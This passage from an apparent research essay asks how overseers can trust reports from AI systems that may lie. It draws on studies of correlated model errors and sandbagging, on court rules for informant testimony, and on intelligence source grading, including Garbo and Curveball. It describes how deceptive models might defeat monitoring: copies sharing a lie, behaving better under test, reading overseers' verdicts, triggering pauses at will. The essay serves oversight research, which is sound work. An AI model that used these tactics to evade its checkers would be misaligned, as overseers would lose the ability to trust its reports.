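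The highest correlations come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is about as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

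These correlations overstate how much the models' reasoning had in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so an event that nobody could have foreseen shifts every model's error in the same direction. On questions with an even chance of either outcome, forecasters who strayed from 50% at random by about 10 points each would show a correlation of 0.96 even with no shared biases. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. Human forecasters were considerably more accurate on the same questions, so many of the models' errors were avoidable.

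### Mistakes and lies

All three studies measured mistakes, and lies may not follow the same pattern. If a model has a false belief, its copies share it, so asking them is unlikely to correct it. But if the model is lying, each copy also has the correct information and may have no reason to hide it in a different conversation. Another company's model may correct some of the first model's mistakes, but it has no inside knowledge of the first model's goals.

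The experiments by Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence about copies. Their models were fairly good at identifying their own lies in a quoted transcript. The model that needed a password to solve mathematics problems at full strength identified its lies with an AUROC of 0.87, even without the password. Quoting the statement in a new conversation generally worked better than asking the model in the same conversation whether it had just lied. This suggests that auditors should question a fresh copy that has not already given an answer.

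The researchers also tried a less informative way of asking again, in which the password model continued conversations by writing the user's next message. The imagined user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions but also to 40% of the right ones, so an objection less than doubles the odds that a solution is wrong.

The results for copies are more encouraging than the studies of mistakes, at least for models that have learned to lie only in certain conversations. They are weaker evidence about a model that lies to achieve a goal, because each copy would have the same reason to protect the lie and might be able to do so without communicating.

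The same question may cause different models to lie together. When encouraged to underperform, the models Hopkins and colleagues tested lied more than 76% of the time. If any two models each lie that often, both must lie in at least 52% of cases, even if their lies overlap as little as possible. When a prompt puts pressure on every model, adding models does not remove that common cause, but asking one of them without the pressure might.

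Researchers could measure how often two models lie on the same questions by testing both under pressure, after confirming that both know the answers. Two models that each lie on 40% of the questions would both lie on 16% of them if their lies were independent, and on 40% if they always lied on the same ones. Researchers could then remove the pressure from one model's prompt to see how much of the overlap came from the prompt and how much from the models.

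### What independence costs

Developers can make reports more independent by using models with different training, but this removes only part of the overlap in their errors. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models of average accuracy from the same company and with the same basic design would give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time when both were wrong. For models from different companies and with different designs, the figure is about 40%, still three times the rate expected by chance. Building a second advanced model to check the first would be extremely expensive. Using a competitor's model costs much less, but it may mean giving the competitor access to confidential work.

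A weaker model can be the better second check if its mistakes are more independent of the first model's. Suppose the first model misses 5% of faults. A strong second model also misses 5% overall, but it misses half of the faults the first one missed, so 2.5% of all faults get past both. A weaker model that misses 15% of faults, independently of the first, would let only 0.75% get past both. But a model too weak to understand the work would miss nearly everything.

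In conventional software, the objection to writing several different versions of a program was mostly the expense. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions now that language models write programs cheaply. But versions from a single model are unlikely to be independent. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code one model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or adding randomness doesn't solve the problem.

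When several models check an AI's work, giving them different evidence may matter more than choosing models with different training. If three models all read the same summary an AI wrote of its work, a false summary can mislead all of them, just as several reports from one informant amount to a single report. One model could instead read the code, another run it, and a third examine logs that the AI could not edit. But each model would then see less and would probably miss more faults on its own than a model that saw everything, because some faults are visible only to someone who compares the code with the log.

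Models that cannot communicate cannot agree on a story or defer to whichever answers first. But isolation also rules out the exchanges between a proposer and a critic that helped some judges in the experiments described earlier. Developers can keep much of that benefit by collecting each model's first answer separately and then letting the models argue. They would also have to close off shared files and memory, where models could leave each other messages. Even complete isolation would not be enough, since the students were told not to confer and still made the same mistakes.

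Models with different incentives are less likely to hide the same fault. A checker rewarded for finding faults has less incentive to hide those in another model's work, especially if it is not a copy of that model with the same goal. But this reward also leads to more invented objections, as happened with the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained to win. People then have to spend time on those objections or require evidence for each one.

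Once the checks are reasonably independent, developers have to decide what to do when the checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. The operators did not need to know which program was wrong, because stopping the trains was safe. Developers could likewise pause the work when models disagree, until a person has looked into the disagreement. This works only if stopping is safe, and it does not catch a lie that both models tell.

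Developers can also measure how often their checks fail together by planting faults. If three checks jointly miss 0.5% of faults, 600 planted faults have a 95% chance of including at least one that all three miss. To show with similar confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than 0.0125%, the rate expected if the checks failed independently, developers would need to plant about 24,000 faults and see no joint misses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the far lower failure rates life-critical software requires, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

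## How do courts act on witnesses they cannot fully trust?

Courts seldom know how often anonymous callers or frightened accomplices lie. They can't run a test comparable to planting faults in an AI's work, which lets developers measure how often their checks miss such faults. Courts still have to decide what police and juries may do based on what such people say. American courts have explained their reasoning most fully in cases about informants' tips, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police have to justify a search by what they knew beforehand.

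### Two questions about a tip

In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), police got a warrant to search for heroin by swearing that a credible person had given them reliable information. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the judge who issues a warrant needs some facts showing how the informant knew about the crime and some showing that the informant was truthful or the information reliable. In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), police had watched a man visit an apartment with two telephones, and an informant said he ran an illegal gambling business there. The police did not explain why they considered the informant reliable or how the informant knew this, so the tip could have been underworld gossip. Many lower courts then treated knowledge and truthfulness as separate requirements that a tip had to meet.

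The Court gave up this two-part test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of living off drug sales. The writer said Sue would soon drive the couple's car to Florida to be loaded with drugs, and Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it home. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida. Federal agents watched him land, spend the night in a motel room registered to Susan Gates, and set off north the next morning in a car with his licence plates. A judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

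Nobody knew who had written the letter or how the writer had learned of the couple's plans, so the Illinois courts excluded the evidence. The Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone would have been inadequate, but it told judges to ask whether everything they knew, taken together, made it fairly probable that a search would find evidence of a crime. Strength on one point could make up for weakness on another. An informant with an unusually good record might not need to explain how he knew something, and a detailed first-hand account could deserve weight even if the informant's motives were doubtful. The letter was also wrong about Sue flying home, since she drove back with Lance. In reply to a dissenting justice, the majority said it had never required informants to be infallible.

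Several states, including Massachusetts and New York, kept the older test under their own constitutions. That test has the advantage of not letting good knowledge make up for a motive to lie, which matters because a well-informed liar is harder to catch. An AI reporting on its own work often knows more about that work than anyone else does, so most of the doubt concerns its truthfulness.

### The plaid shirt and the hidden gun

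The police in *Gates* had confirmed only innocent details, such as a flight and a night in a motel. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much such details prove. An anonymous caller told police that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment building at a certain time, in a brown station wagon with a broken taillight, and drive to Dobey's Motel with cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers saw her leave the building empty-handed, get into the car and take the most direct route towards the motel. They stopped her just before she reached it and, with her permission, searched the car and found marijuana in a case.

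The majority upheld the stop but called the case close. It reasoned that anyone could have described the parked car, but few people would have known where White was about to go, and someone who knew her plans might well know about her crimes. Justice Stevens disagreed. He pointed out that White might have worked the evening shift at the motel, and that many people make the same journey every day with neighbours who know where they are going but not what is in their briefcases.

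Ten years later, in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a tip that had predicted nothing. An anonymous caller had reported that a young black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular bus stop with a gun. Officers found three young black men there, one in a plaid shirt, and searched them all. The one in the plaid shirt had a gun. Florida argued that the accurate description had shown the tip to be reliable. The Court answered that the description only helped police find the person the caller meant to accuse, and did not show that the caller knew about a concealed crime. Finding the gun could not justify the search either, because the officers hadn't known about it when they decided to search.

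Suppose police think there is a 20% chance that a caller knows about a crime. A caller with a grudge can see a plaid shirt as easily as one who knows about the crime, so finding the shirt leaves the chance at 20%. Now suppose the caller predicts a journey, which someone with inside knowledge would get right 90% of the time and anyone else 10% of the time. If the prediction comes true, the chance rises to 69%. But if Stevens is right that an ordinary neighbour could often predict the journey, say, 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 27%.

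Reviewers learn almost nothing about whether an AI has hidden a fault by checking that its report accurately lists every file it changed and every test it ran. A deceptive system would get those details right too, much as it would tell the truth when little was at stake. Reviewers learn more when the report leads them to a serious problem they had no other way of suspecting. Even then, the system may not have disclosed every other problem.

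### A report from the roadside

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), a 911 caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had just run her off the road, and gave its number plate. Police found the truck about 19 miles away, followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it on suspicion of drunk driving. They found 30 pounds of marijuana. The justices upheld the stop by five votes to four, reasoning that the caller claimed to have seen the event herself, that she called so soon afterwards that she had little time to make something up, and that the emergency system can trace callers, which discourages false reports.

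Justice Scalia found none of this convincing. He objected that saying you saw something is no evidence that you did, and that call tracing deters lying only among callers who know about it. He also thought the five minutes of careful driving should have counted against the tip, since a drunk driver can't choose to drive soberly when a police car appears.

Developers can use some of the majority's reasoning. They can record which copy of a model wrote a report, and they can ask for reports during a task, before the model learns what its reviewers have found. But promptness makes a person's report more credible because people usually need time to invent a convincing story, and a language model can write a false account as quickly as a true one. Scalia's point about the driving applies better to models. If an admission or an assurance implies something that reviewers should be able to see, and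 they look and don't see it, they should trust the report less.

### Why accomplices need support

An accomplice usually knows a crime in detail, which makes a false accusation easy. He can describe a robbery exactly as it happened but name an innocent man in place of the brother who helped him. California therefore forbids a conviction on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the defendant with the crime. Evidence that the crime took place as the accomplice described is not enough. Federal courts have no such requirement, but their judges commonly warn juries to treat accomplice testimony with care.

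In 2011, California extended the corroboration requirement to jailhouse informants, prisoners who testify about what another prisoner told them. One informant can corroborate another only if the side calling them shows that the two have not communicated about the testimony. This rule addresses the most obvious way for two witnesses to tell the same lie, which is to agree on it beforehand. It does less about their shared incentive to lie, since two prisoners who have never met can each invent a confession by the defendant to get out of jail sooner.

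Scotland goes much further and requires corroboration in almost all criminal cases, however trustworthy the main witness seems. In *Moorov v HM Advocate* (1930), a series of women accused a Glasgow man who had employed them of assault, and in most cases the woman was the only witness to the assault she described. The court held that such accounts could corroborate one another if the offences were closely enough connected in time, character and circumstances. Several women are very unlikely to have invented such similar stories independently, though this reasoning fails if they colluded.

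In Scotland, a confession needs supporting evidence, which can come from details that only the culprit was likely to know. In 1958, the serial killer Peter Manuel led police to the field where he had buried one of his victims, a grave hidden from everyone else. This kind of support is strong only if the police did not already know the detail, because an interrogator can let it slip and then hear it back in a confession. Developers who question a model about a suspected fault run the same risk if their questions describe the fault.

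Under the Scottish rule, some truthful accounts go unused because nothing corroborates them, particularly accounts of crimes committed in private. A developer who required corroboration for every admission would likewise disregard some true warnings. It would make more sense to let an unsupported admission start an investigation, but require corroboration before a drastic response.

### Statements that hurt the speaker

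American courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that one side offers to prove what the statement asserts. One exception applies when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs circumstances that clearly support it.

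The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car. He admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson, and then refused to testify. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. A courier may get a lighter sentence by naming a boss, and a true admission can make a false accusation next to it more believable.

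An AI's admissions are more trustworthy than its assurances for a related reason, but the comparison with court witnesses has limits. An agent might admit a small error while blaming another program for the serious one, so reviewers should judge each claim separately. OpenAI's confession training also removes the penalty for admitting a fault, so reviewers can't trust a confession on the ground that the model risked a penalty by making it. They have to rely on the model's false-admission rate instead.

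### One lie and the rest of the testimony

Under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), a jury that catches a witness in one lie should reject all of that witness's testimony. Courts that still use the maxim generally tell jurors only that they may do this, and only if the witness knowingly lied about something important. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought the maxim worthless. Jurors are free to disbelieve a witness anyway, and people who lie about one matter often tell the truth about others. A man hiding an affair may lie about where he was on the night of a robbery and still describe the robber accurately.

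*Gates* contains a positive version of the same inference, that an informant who is right about some things is more probably right about others. Both versions assume that the statements have something in common. In *J.L.*, the statement about the shirt had too little in common with the statement about the gun to support it.

An AI system's lie in one setting may reveal fairly little about its honesty in another, since the models that Zaman and colleagues ranked as most manipulative in one environment were often not the most manipulative in others. A lie in an honest-only channel would be far more damaging, because every other statement there relies on the same promise of honesty. Courts are also right to ask whether a witness knew that a statement was false. If a model reports a wrong date through confusion, the error is evidence about its accuracy, and users should mainly worry about similar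 mistakes.

### Rewards for testimony

Prosecutors often need testimony from people who were involved in a crime, and these people seldom testify without getting something in return. In a cooperation agreement, a defendant usually pleads guilty and promises to testify truthfully, and the prosecutor asks the judge for a lighter sentence. *Unreliable and Unregulated Informants*, by the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, lists other benefits that jailhouse informants receive, including reduced charges, money and special privileges in prison.

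These deals bring out true testimony that people would otherwise withhold, but they also attract fabricated testimony. Suppose 20 prisoners in a group of 1,000 have heard a real confession. Without a reward, 4 of them come forward, along with one prisoner who has made a confession up, so 80% of the reports are true. A generous reward persuades 18 of the 20 to speak, but it also tempts a tenth of the other 980 to invent a confession. There are now 18 true reports and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are true. Prosecutors hear from 14 more honest witnesses, but they can no longer easily tell which witnesses are honest.

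The prosecutor usually decides whether a witness has earned the reward. An agreement may require the truth, but the witness can see which version of events the prosecutor believes. The judge model in confession training has a similar influence on what a model confesses. In 1998, three federal appeals judges in Denver held that promising leniency for testimony broke the law against paying witnesses. The full court rejected their reading the next year, and the practice continues.

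Courts rely heavily on disclosure. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because jurors had not learned that the key witness had been promised he would not face prosecution. According to ProPublica's *30 Years of Jailhouse Snitch Scandals*, an Oklahoma appeals court went further in 2000 and required prosecutors to reveal a jailhouse informant's criminal record, any promises made for the testimony, the other cases in which the informant had testified, and any recantations. The equivalent for an AI would be a record of what its training rewarded, what it had reported before, and which of those reports turned out to be false.

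### Wrongful convictions

The Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Research Elevates Concerns over Snitch Testimony* (2015) gives figures from the National Registry of Exonerations, which records American cases where courts or officials cleared a convicted person. Jailhouse informants played a part in 119 of its 1,567 cases, or 8%. The share was 15% in murder cases and 23% in cases with a death sentence.

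Studies of DNA exonerations give higher overall figures. Heath, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes the Snitch Recants*, found such testimony in 15% of the first 375 cases, while the Innocence Project's *Informing injustice* reports it in nearly 20% of 367. The two sets of cases must overlap almost completely, so the gap probably reflects different definitions of an informant.

These numbers don't measure how often informants lie, because nobody knows how many told the truth in the cases that courts never reopened. The numbers rise with the seriousness of the crime, which resembles the fear that an AI's lies will be concentrated in critical cases. Prosecutors under pressure to solve a murder may offer more for testimony and examine its weaknesses less closely. But informants may just appear more often in murder trials, and lawyers may find more of the errors behind death sentences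 because they examine them more closely than other convictions.

Agreement between informants is weaker evidence than it seems when they hope for the same kind of reward, because they share a reason to lie. Wisconsin Watch reports that William Avery, a Milwaukee man, received a 40-year sentence for a 1998 killing after three jailhouse informants claimed that he had confessed. Two later withdrew their statements, and in 2010 a court overturned the conviction after DNA tests pointed to a serial killer.

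### Weak evidence and reversible steps

Courts usually judge whether a source is reliable enough for a particular action, rather than whether it is reliable in general. In *White*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that police can make a brief stop based on less information, and less reliable information, than a search requires. A conviction requires far more than a stop or a search.

| Action | What US law generally requires | Comparable response to an AI's report |
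|---|---|---|
| A brief stop | Reasonable suspicion | Pause the task and read the logs |
| A search or an arrest | Probable cause, or a fair probability | Cut off the system's access and audit its work |
| A conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Retire the system, or give it powers that nobody can take back |

Each step can produce the evidence for the next. The anonymous caller's word would never have been enough to convict Vanessa White, but it justified a stop. The stop led to a search, and the police found drugs, which were the proof. Once they had the drugs, it hardly mattered whether the caller was honest. Similarly, developers could pause an agent because another model had accused it, then use the logs to decide what to do next.

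The required proof rises with the harm of a mistake. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, as the jurist William Blackstone's ratio suggests, a jury should convict only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt. A short police stop does much less harm, but it still does some, as in *J.L.*, where the officers also searched two young men whom nobody had accused. Reported cases make tips look more reliable than they are, because people seldom ask a court to exclude evidence when the police found nothing.

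Greater danger may also justify acting on a less reliable report. Florida's supporters wanted a special rule for tips about guns, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create one because it would have let anyone have an enemy searched just by mentioning a gun. The justices left open whether a report of a bomb might justify a search without the usual signs of reliability. An AI that warned of an imminent disaster would raise the same question. Pausing would be a sensible response even to a doubtful warning if the pause did little harm and was easy to reverse, but a hostile system could learn to trigger pauses at will.

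The cases also concern accusations, while the safety plans depend largely on assurances. Releasing a powerful system because an AI has vouched for it may be impossible to undo, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table even though nobody is being punished. Bail may be the closest legal comparison. A court that doubts a defendant's promise to return for trial can demand a deposit or a passport, and can keep the defendant in custody if neither would be enough.

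### Witnesses that cannot be sworn in

Much of a court's confidence in testimony comes from the trial itself. The witness swears an oath, risks prison for perjury and answers questions from a lawyer who wants to expose any lie. Developers can question an AI more thoroughly than any lawyer could question a person, because they can put the same question to many fresh copies and examine the model's internal signals. But a lawyer can also use a witness's nervousness and fatigue, and a model may show nothing comparable. The threat of perjury charges also has no obvious counterpart, unless the model values something it could lose.

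In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth compares machines to human witnesses. She argues that when a court relies on a machine's output as a claim about the world, the opposing side needs ways to test the machine's credibility. She suggests measures such as giving that side access to the program before trial and, in some cases, requiring corroboration. She was writing mainly about devices such as breath-testing machines and DNA software, which can make errors because of their design, without any intention to deceive.

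American courts already accept evidence from drug-sniffing dogs, which can't be cross-examined or punished for perjury. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests, though the defendant may challenge those tests. Florida's highest court had wanted records of the dog's work in the field. The justices thought these could mislead, because police usually don't search a car when the dog ignores it and so never discover what it missed. Similarly, developers who rely on an AI's assurances in everyday use may never discover the faults it didn't report, which is a good reason to test it with planted faults. Unlike a dog, however, an AI may have a reason to perform better when it recognises a test.

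Courts also have centuries of experience with human motives. Jurors can understand why a man facing twenty years in prison might accuse his cellmate, or why a mother might lie for her son. They sometimes misjudge such people, as the wrongful convictions show, but they know roughly what to be suspicious of. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, and a model may give a false answer because of a quirk in its training that no juror would think to ask about. However, developers choose what a model's training rewards, whereas courts have no control over what shaped their witnesses.

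## How do intelligence agencies act on sources they cannot fully trust?

Intelligence agencies have to judge doubtful sources without most of the protections of a trial, such as oaths and cross-examination. An agency may never meet the person who wrote a spy's report, and an enemy may have dictated it. Many agencies use a two-character grade to record how much they trust such a report.

### A letter and a number

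During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a system, now called the Admiralty Code, that grades each piece of intelligence with a letter and a number. The letter grades the source, mainly on its past performance, and the number grades the information, mainly on how well it agrees with other sources' reports. NATO still uses a version of the system.

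| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, as with a source nobody has used before, so they are not the worst grades.

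Under the older NATO standard, in the extract that Dragos reproduces, graders judge the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information independently, because a trusted agent can pass on a false rumour and a known liar can report something that a photograph confirms. The agent's rumour might be graded A5 (completely reliable source, improbable information) and the liar's report E1 (unreliable source, confirmed information).

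Separate grades also help prevent double counting. If other evidence makes a claim 10% likely and a source's report multiplies the odds by 5, the claim is then about 36% likely. But if the grader has already raised the claim's grade because the source is good, and the next reader allows for the source again, the odds are multiplied by 5 twice and the claim seems 74% likely.

Under the older standard, information that conflicts with a target's established behaviour is rated 5, or "improbable", even if it correctly reports that the target has changed course. The first warning about an AI system with a long clean record would get the same rating.

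### How analysts use the grades

In practice, graders tend to merge the two scales. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1968 study in which most grades paired matching ranks, such as A1, B2 or C3. Later work by Miron and colleagues suggested that graders use the source's reliability to judge the information's credibility, but not the reverse.

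People who receive the grades don't read them consistently either. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked US Army captains to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given reports with different grades, and separately to put a probability on each grade. In about a third of cases, a captain's probabilities did not match his own choices.

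Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to rate information from its grades alone. The analysts thought an E1 somewhat more likely to be accurate than an A5, but rated the A5 as more trustworthy, although the question was about the information, not the source. If a 1 means that other sources have confirmed the report, the letter should hardly matter. In a second experiment, 175 people without intelligence training gave broadly similar answers, so experience with the system may have little effect on the ratings.

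It is less certain that clashing grades make readers more erratic. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* that analysts who rated the same grade twice were less consistent for an A5 or E1 than for an A1 or E5. When Kelly and colleagues measured consistency differently, the pattern disappeared, even in the older data. The earlier measure had made ratings near the ends of the scale, where an A1 or E5 usually falls, look more consistent.

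Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, object that such systems hide how subjective these judgments are and give analysts no guidance in making them. They propose that analysts estimate the probability that a piece of information is accurate and revise that estimate as they learn more. This would remove some of the vagueness, but an analyst who misjudged the source would still get the probability wrong.

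The letter also resembles average honesty because it summarises how a source has performed on whatever it has reported. Two wartime and post-war cases show what can go wrong when the next report matters far more than the earlier ones.

### Building a record for Normandy

By the middle of the Second World War, Britain controlled nearly all the agents Germany believed it had in the country. MI5, the British security service, had caught some and recruited others who offered to change sides, and it had them keep reporting to Germany. The Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, decided what information the agents could send.

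The agents had to supply real information, because the Germans could check some of it. The committee looked for facts that were harmless, that Germany probably knew already, or that would arrive too late to use. The most successful agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He invented a network of more than twenty sub-agents, and the Germans paid for it. He also wrote a letter with accurate details of the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. It was postmarked before the landings but arrived after them. His German controllers regretted the delay and were impressed by the report.

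The British repeated the trick on D-Day, 6 June 1944. They let Garbo radio a warning in the early hours, too late for the Germans to do much with it, and the German operator in Madrid didn't answer until the morning. Three days later Garbo sent the lie that his earlier reports had prepared the Germans to believe. He said the Normandy landings were a diversion and the main attack would come near Calais.

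His message supported a much larger deception, Fortitude South. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, describes how the Allies also simulated troop concentrations in south-east England, spread rumours and chose bombing targets to suggest a landing at Calais. Powerful German forces waited near Calais for six weeks after D-Day for an invasion that never came.

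It is hard to say how much of this was due to the agents' good record. The Germans already thought Calais the most likely target, and Richards Heuer argues in a chapter of the same study that people seldom escape a deception that fits what they already believe, even when they suspect one. The British could also read many of the German intelligence service's coded messages, so they knew which reports it believed. Daniel and colleagues call such feedback a key element in successful deception. An AI that could read its overseers' notes or see its monitors' verdicts would have the same advantage.

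The agents resembled the secret resources in Axelrod's model, which a government saves for an occasion that justifies losing them. But Germany never learned that Garbo had lied. He told the Germans that the Allies had dropped the Calais plan because Normandy had gone so well, and in July 1944 Germany awarded him the Iron Cross. A false statement about someone's plans is hard to expose because plans do change. If an AI lied when it forecast that a design would be safe, or when it described what it had meant to do, the lie could similarly go undetected even after a bad outcome.

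The Germans might have learned more by counting only the reports that were important and arrived in time to act on. If a genuine spy's important reports came too late half the time and a controlled agent's always did, five late reports in a row would turn odds of 9 to 1 that an agent was genuine into odds of about 3.6 to 1 that he was controlled. This assumes the delays had no common innocent cause, such as slow post. Developers could score an AI's admissions in the same way, crediting only admissions of serious faults that they had not already found and could still correct.

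### Curveball

Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's human intelligence service, circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. His claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities was a lie. *Case Study*, a chapter of the 2005 report by the Silberman-Robb Commission, an official American inquiry, explains how his story came to support the case for war.

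Curveball was run by a foreign intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies as Germany's. That service debriefed him and refused to give the Americans direct access. Defense HUMINT saw its role as only passing on his reports, and left it to analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could tell whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, and it was. Neither group took responsibility for checking whether he had been where he said or why he was talking.

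The commission found a series of warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American officer meets Curveball, who seems hung over and speaks excellent English, though his handlers had said he spoke none | CIA weapons analysts hear of the officer's concerns but still believe the reports |
| 2001 | Images of a key site show a wall across the path the mobile trailers supposedly used | Analysts suggest the wall may be a temporary structure meant to deceive them |
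| April 2002 | A second foreign service notes inconsistencies and behaviour typical of fabricators | That service and the analysts continue to back his reporting |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the handling service privately tells a CIA division chief that Curveball may be a fabricator | The chief passes this on but assumes that other sources support the case |
| December 2002 | A CIA operations officer argues that nobody should rely on him | A weapons analyst defends him and prevails |

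In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the agencies' joint view, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The new estimate attributed its information about the mobile facilities to multiple sources, but there were only three besides Curveball, and each had provided one report. American officials had already labelled one of the three a fabricator, and another withdrew his claim in 2003. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a reader would naturally take the word to mean that Curveball himself was trustworthy.

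Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, both major official investigations found that the claim rested mainly on Curveball. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him about the warnings. Some CIA officers recalled raising doubts with the agency's director and his deputy, but both either denied it or did not remember. The commission noted that the criticism grew milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

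After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. He also claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was abroad at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May and concluded that he had probably lied to obtain asylum.

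### One source that looks like many

Senior officials had received a steady stream of alarming reports. The commission observes that daily reports on one subject seem to confirm one another even if they all come from the same source. Suppose a claim starts out 20% likely and one report from a source triples the odds, making it 43% likely. Someone who treated five such reports as independent would put it at 98%, but if the later four only repeat the first, it is still 43% likely.

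In circular reporting, a claim returns by a different route and seems to support itself. In spring 2003, the American-led coalition acquired two trailers in Iraq, and the CIA presented them as evidence of the biological programme Curveball had described. When shown photographs, Curveball recognised components like those in his story. The trailers therefore seemed to confirm the same account that had been used to interpret them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

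Other support for Curveball's claims was also weaker than it looked. A CIA memorandum from December 2002 listed American contractors' "replication" of the mobile design as a reason to trust him. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated and concluded that the contractors had produced only drawings. A false claim can also strengthen belief in a different one. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on confidence about its biological weapons.

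The analysts erred through suspicion as well as gullibility. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and they were determined not to be fooled again, so they took Iraqi denials as a cover story and failed searches as proof that the weapons were well hidden. Once they explained away every contrary sign as deception, no evidence could have changed their minds. In fact, Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s. Overseers convinced that an AI was scheming could make the same mistake, dismissing its truthful reports and readily believing another model that accused it.

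### Grading each claim

Agencies have long told staff to grade a claim separately from its source, with modest success, since staff still tend to give the two matching grades. The rule would have helped with Curveball if someone had recorded that his account was plausible but his reliability was unknown. Grading him F, the mark for a source whose reliability can't be judged, would have been more accurate than calling him "credible".

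Developers can apply this rule more strictly to AI. They can remove the model's name from a report before someone checks the claim. Removing a spy's name seldom hides the source when only one person could have known the material. Developers can also give a model a separate letter for each kind of question, since a model that reports test results honestly may still hide a goal. These letters are harder to keep up to date than a spy's, because retraining can change a model overnight. A new version should arguably start at F for questions about its own conduct until developers have tested it.

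The number causes more trouble, because few assurances that nothing is wrong can ever earn a 1.

### Following reports to their origin

Tracing works well when agencies do it and keep the result attached to the report. One false source came to American attention through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT first questioned him in February 2002 and warned in May that he was a fabricator. But it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning themselves. By July the report was back in use, and it reached both the October estimate and Powell's speech. Defense HUMINT later began attaching such warnings electronically. In 2005, the commission still found no system that tracked which finished assessments depended on which sources.

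Software can do much of this automatically for AI. It can record which model wrote a statement, what the model had read, and which later documents used the statement. If a model turns out to have lied, developers can use the record to find what depended on the lie. The record must be kept outside the model's control, and it can't capture everything. A summary may reword a false claim, or a later model may train on the claim and repeat it with no visible link to the first model. Even a perfect record would not show that two reports were independent, since similar models can make the same mistake separately.

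### What would the source gain by lying now?

The CIA officer who argued against Curveball in December 2002 had noticed that he became less helpful once he no longer needed help to resettle. She also thought he had been embellishing. Considering his motives led her close to the explanation the agency adopted in 2004, but she did not win the argument at the time. A motive to lie is weak evidence by itself, since many truthful defectors also want asylum. The agency should have responded by checking his employment and travel, which could have settled the matter, although this would have been far harder in Iraq before the invasion than after it.

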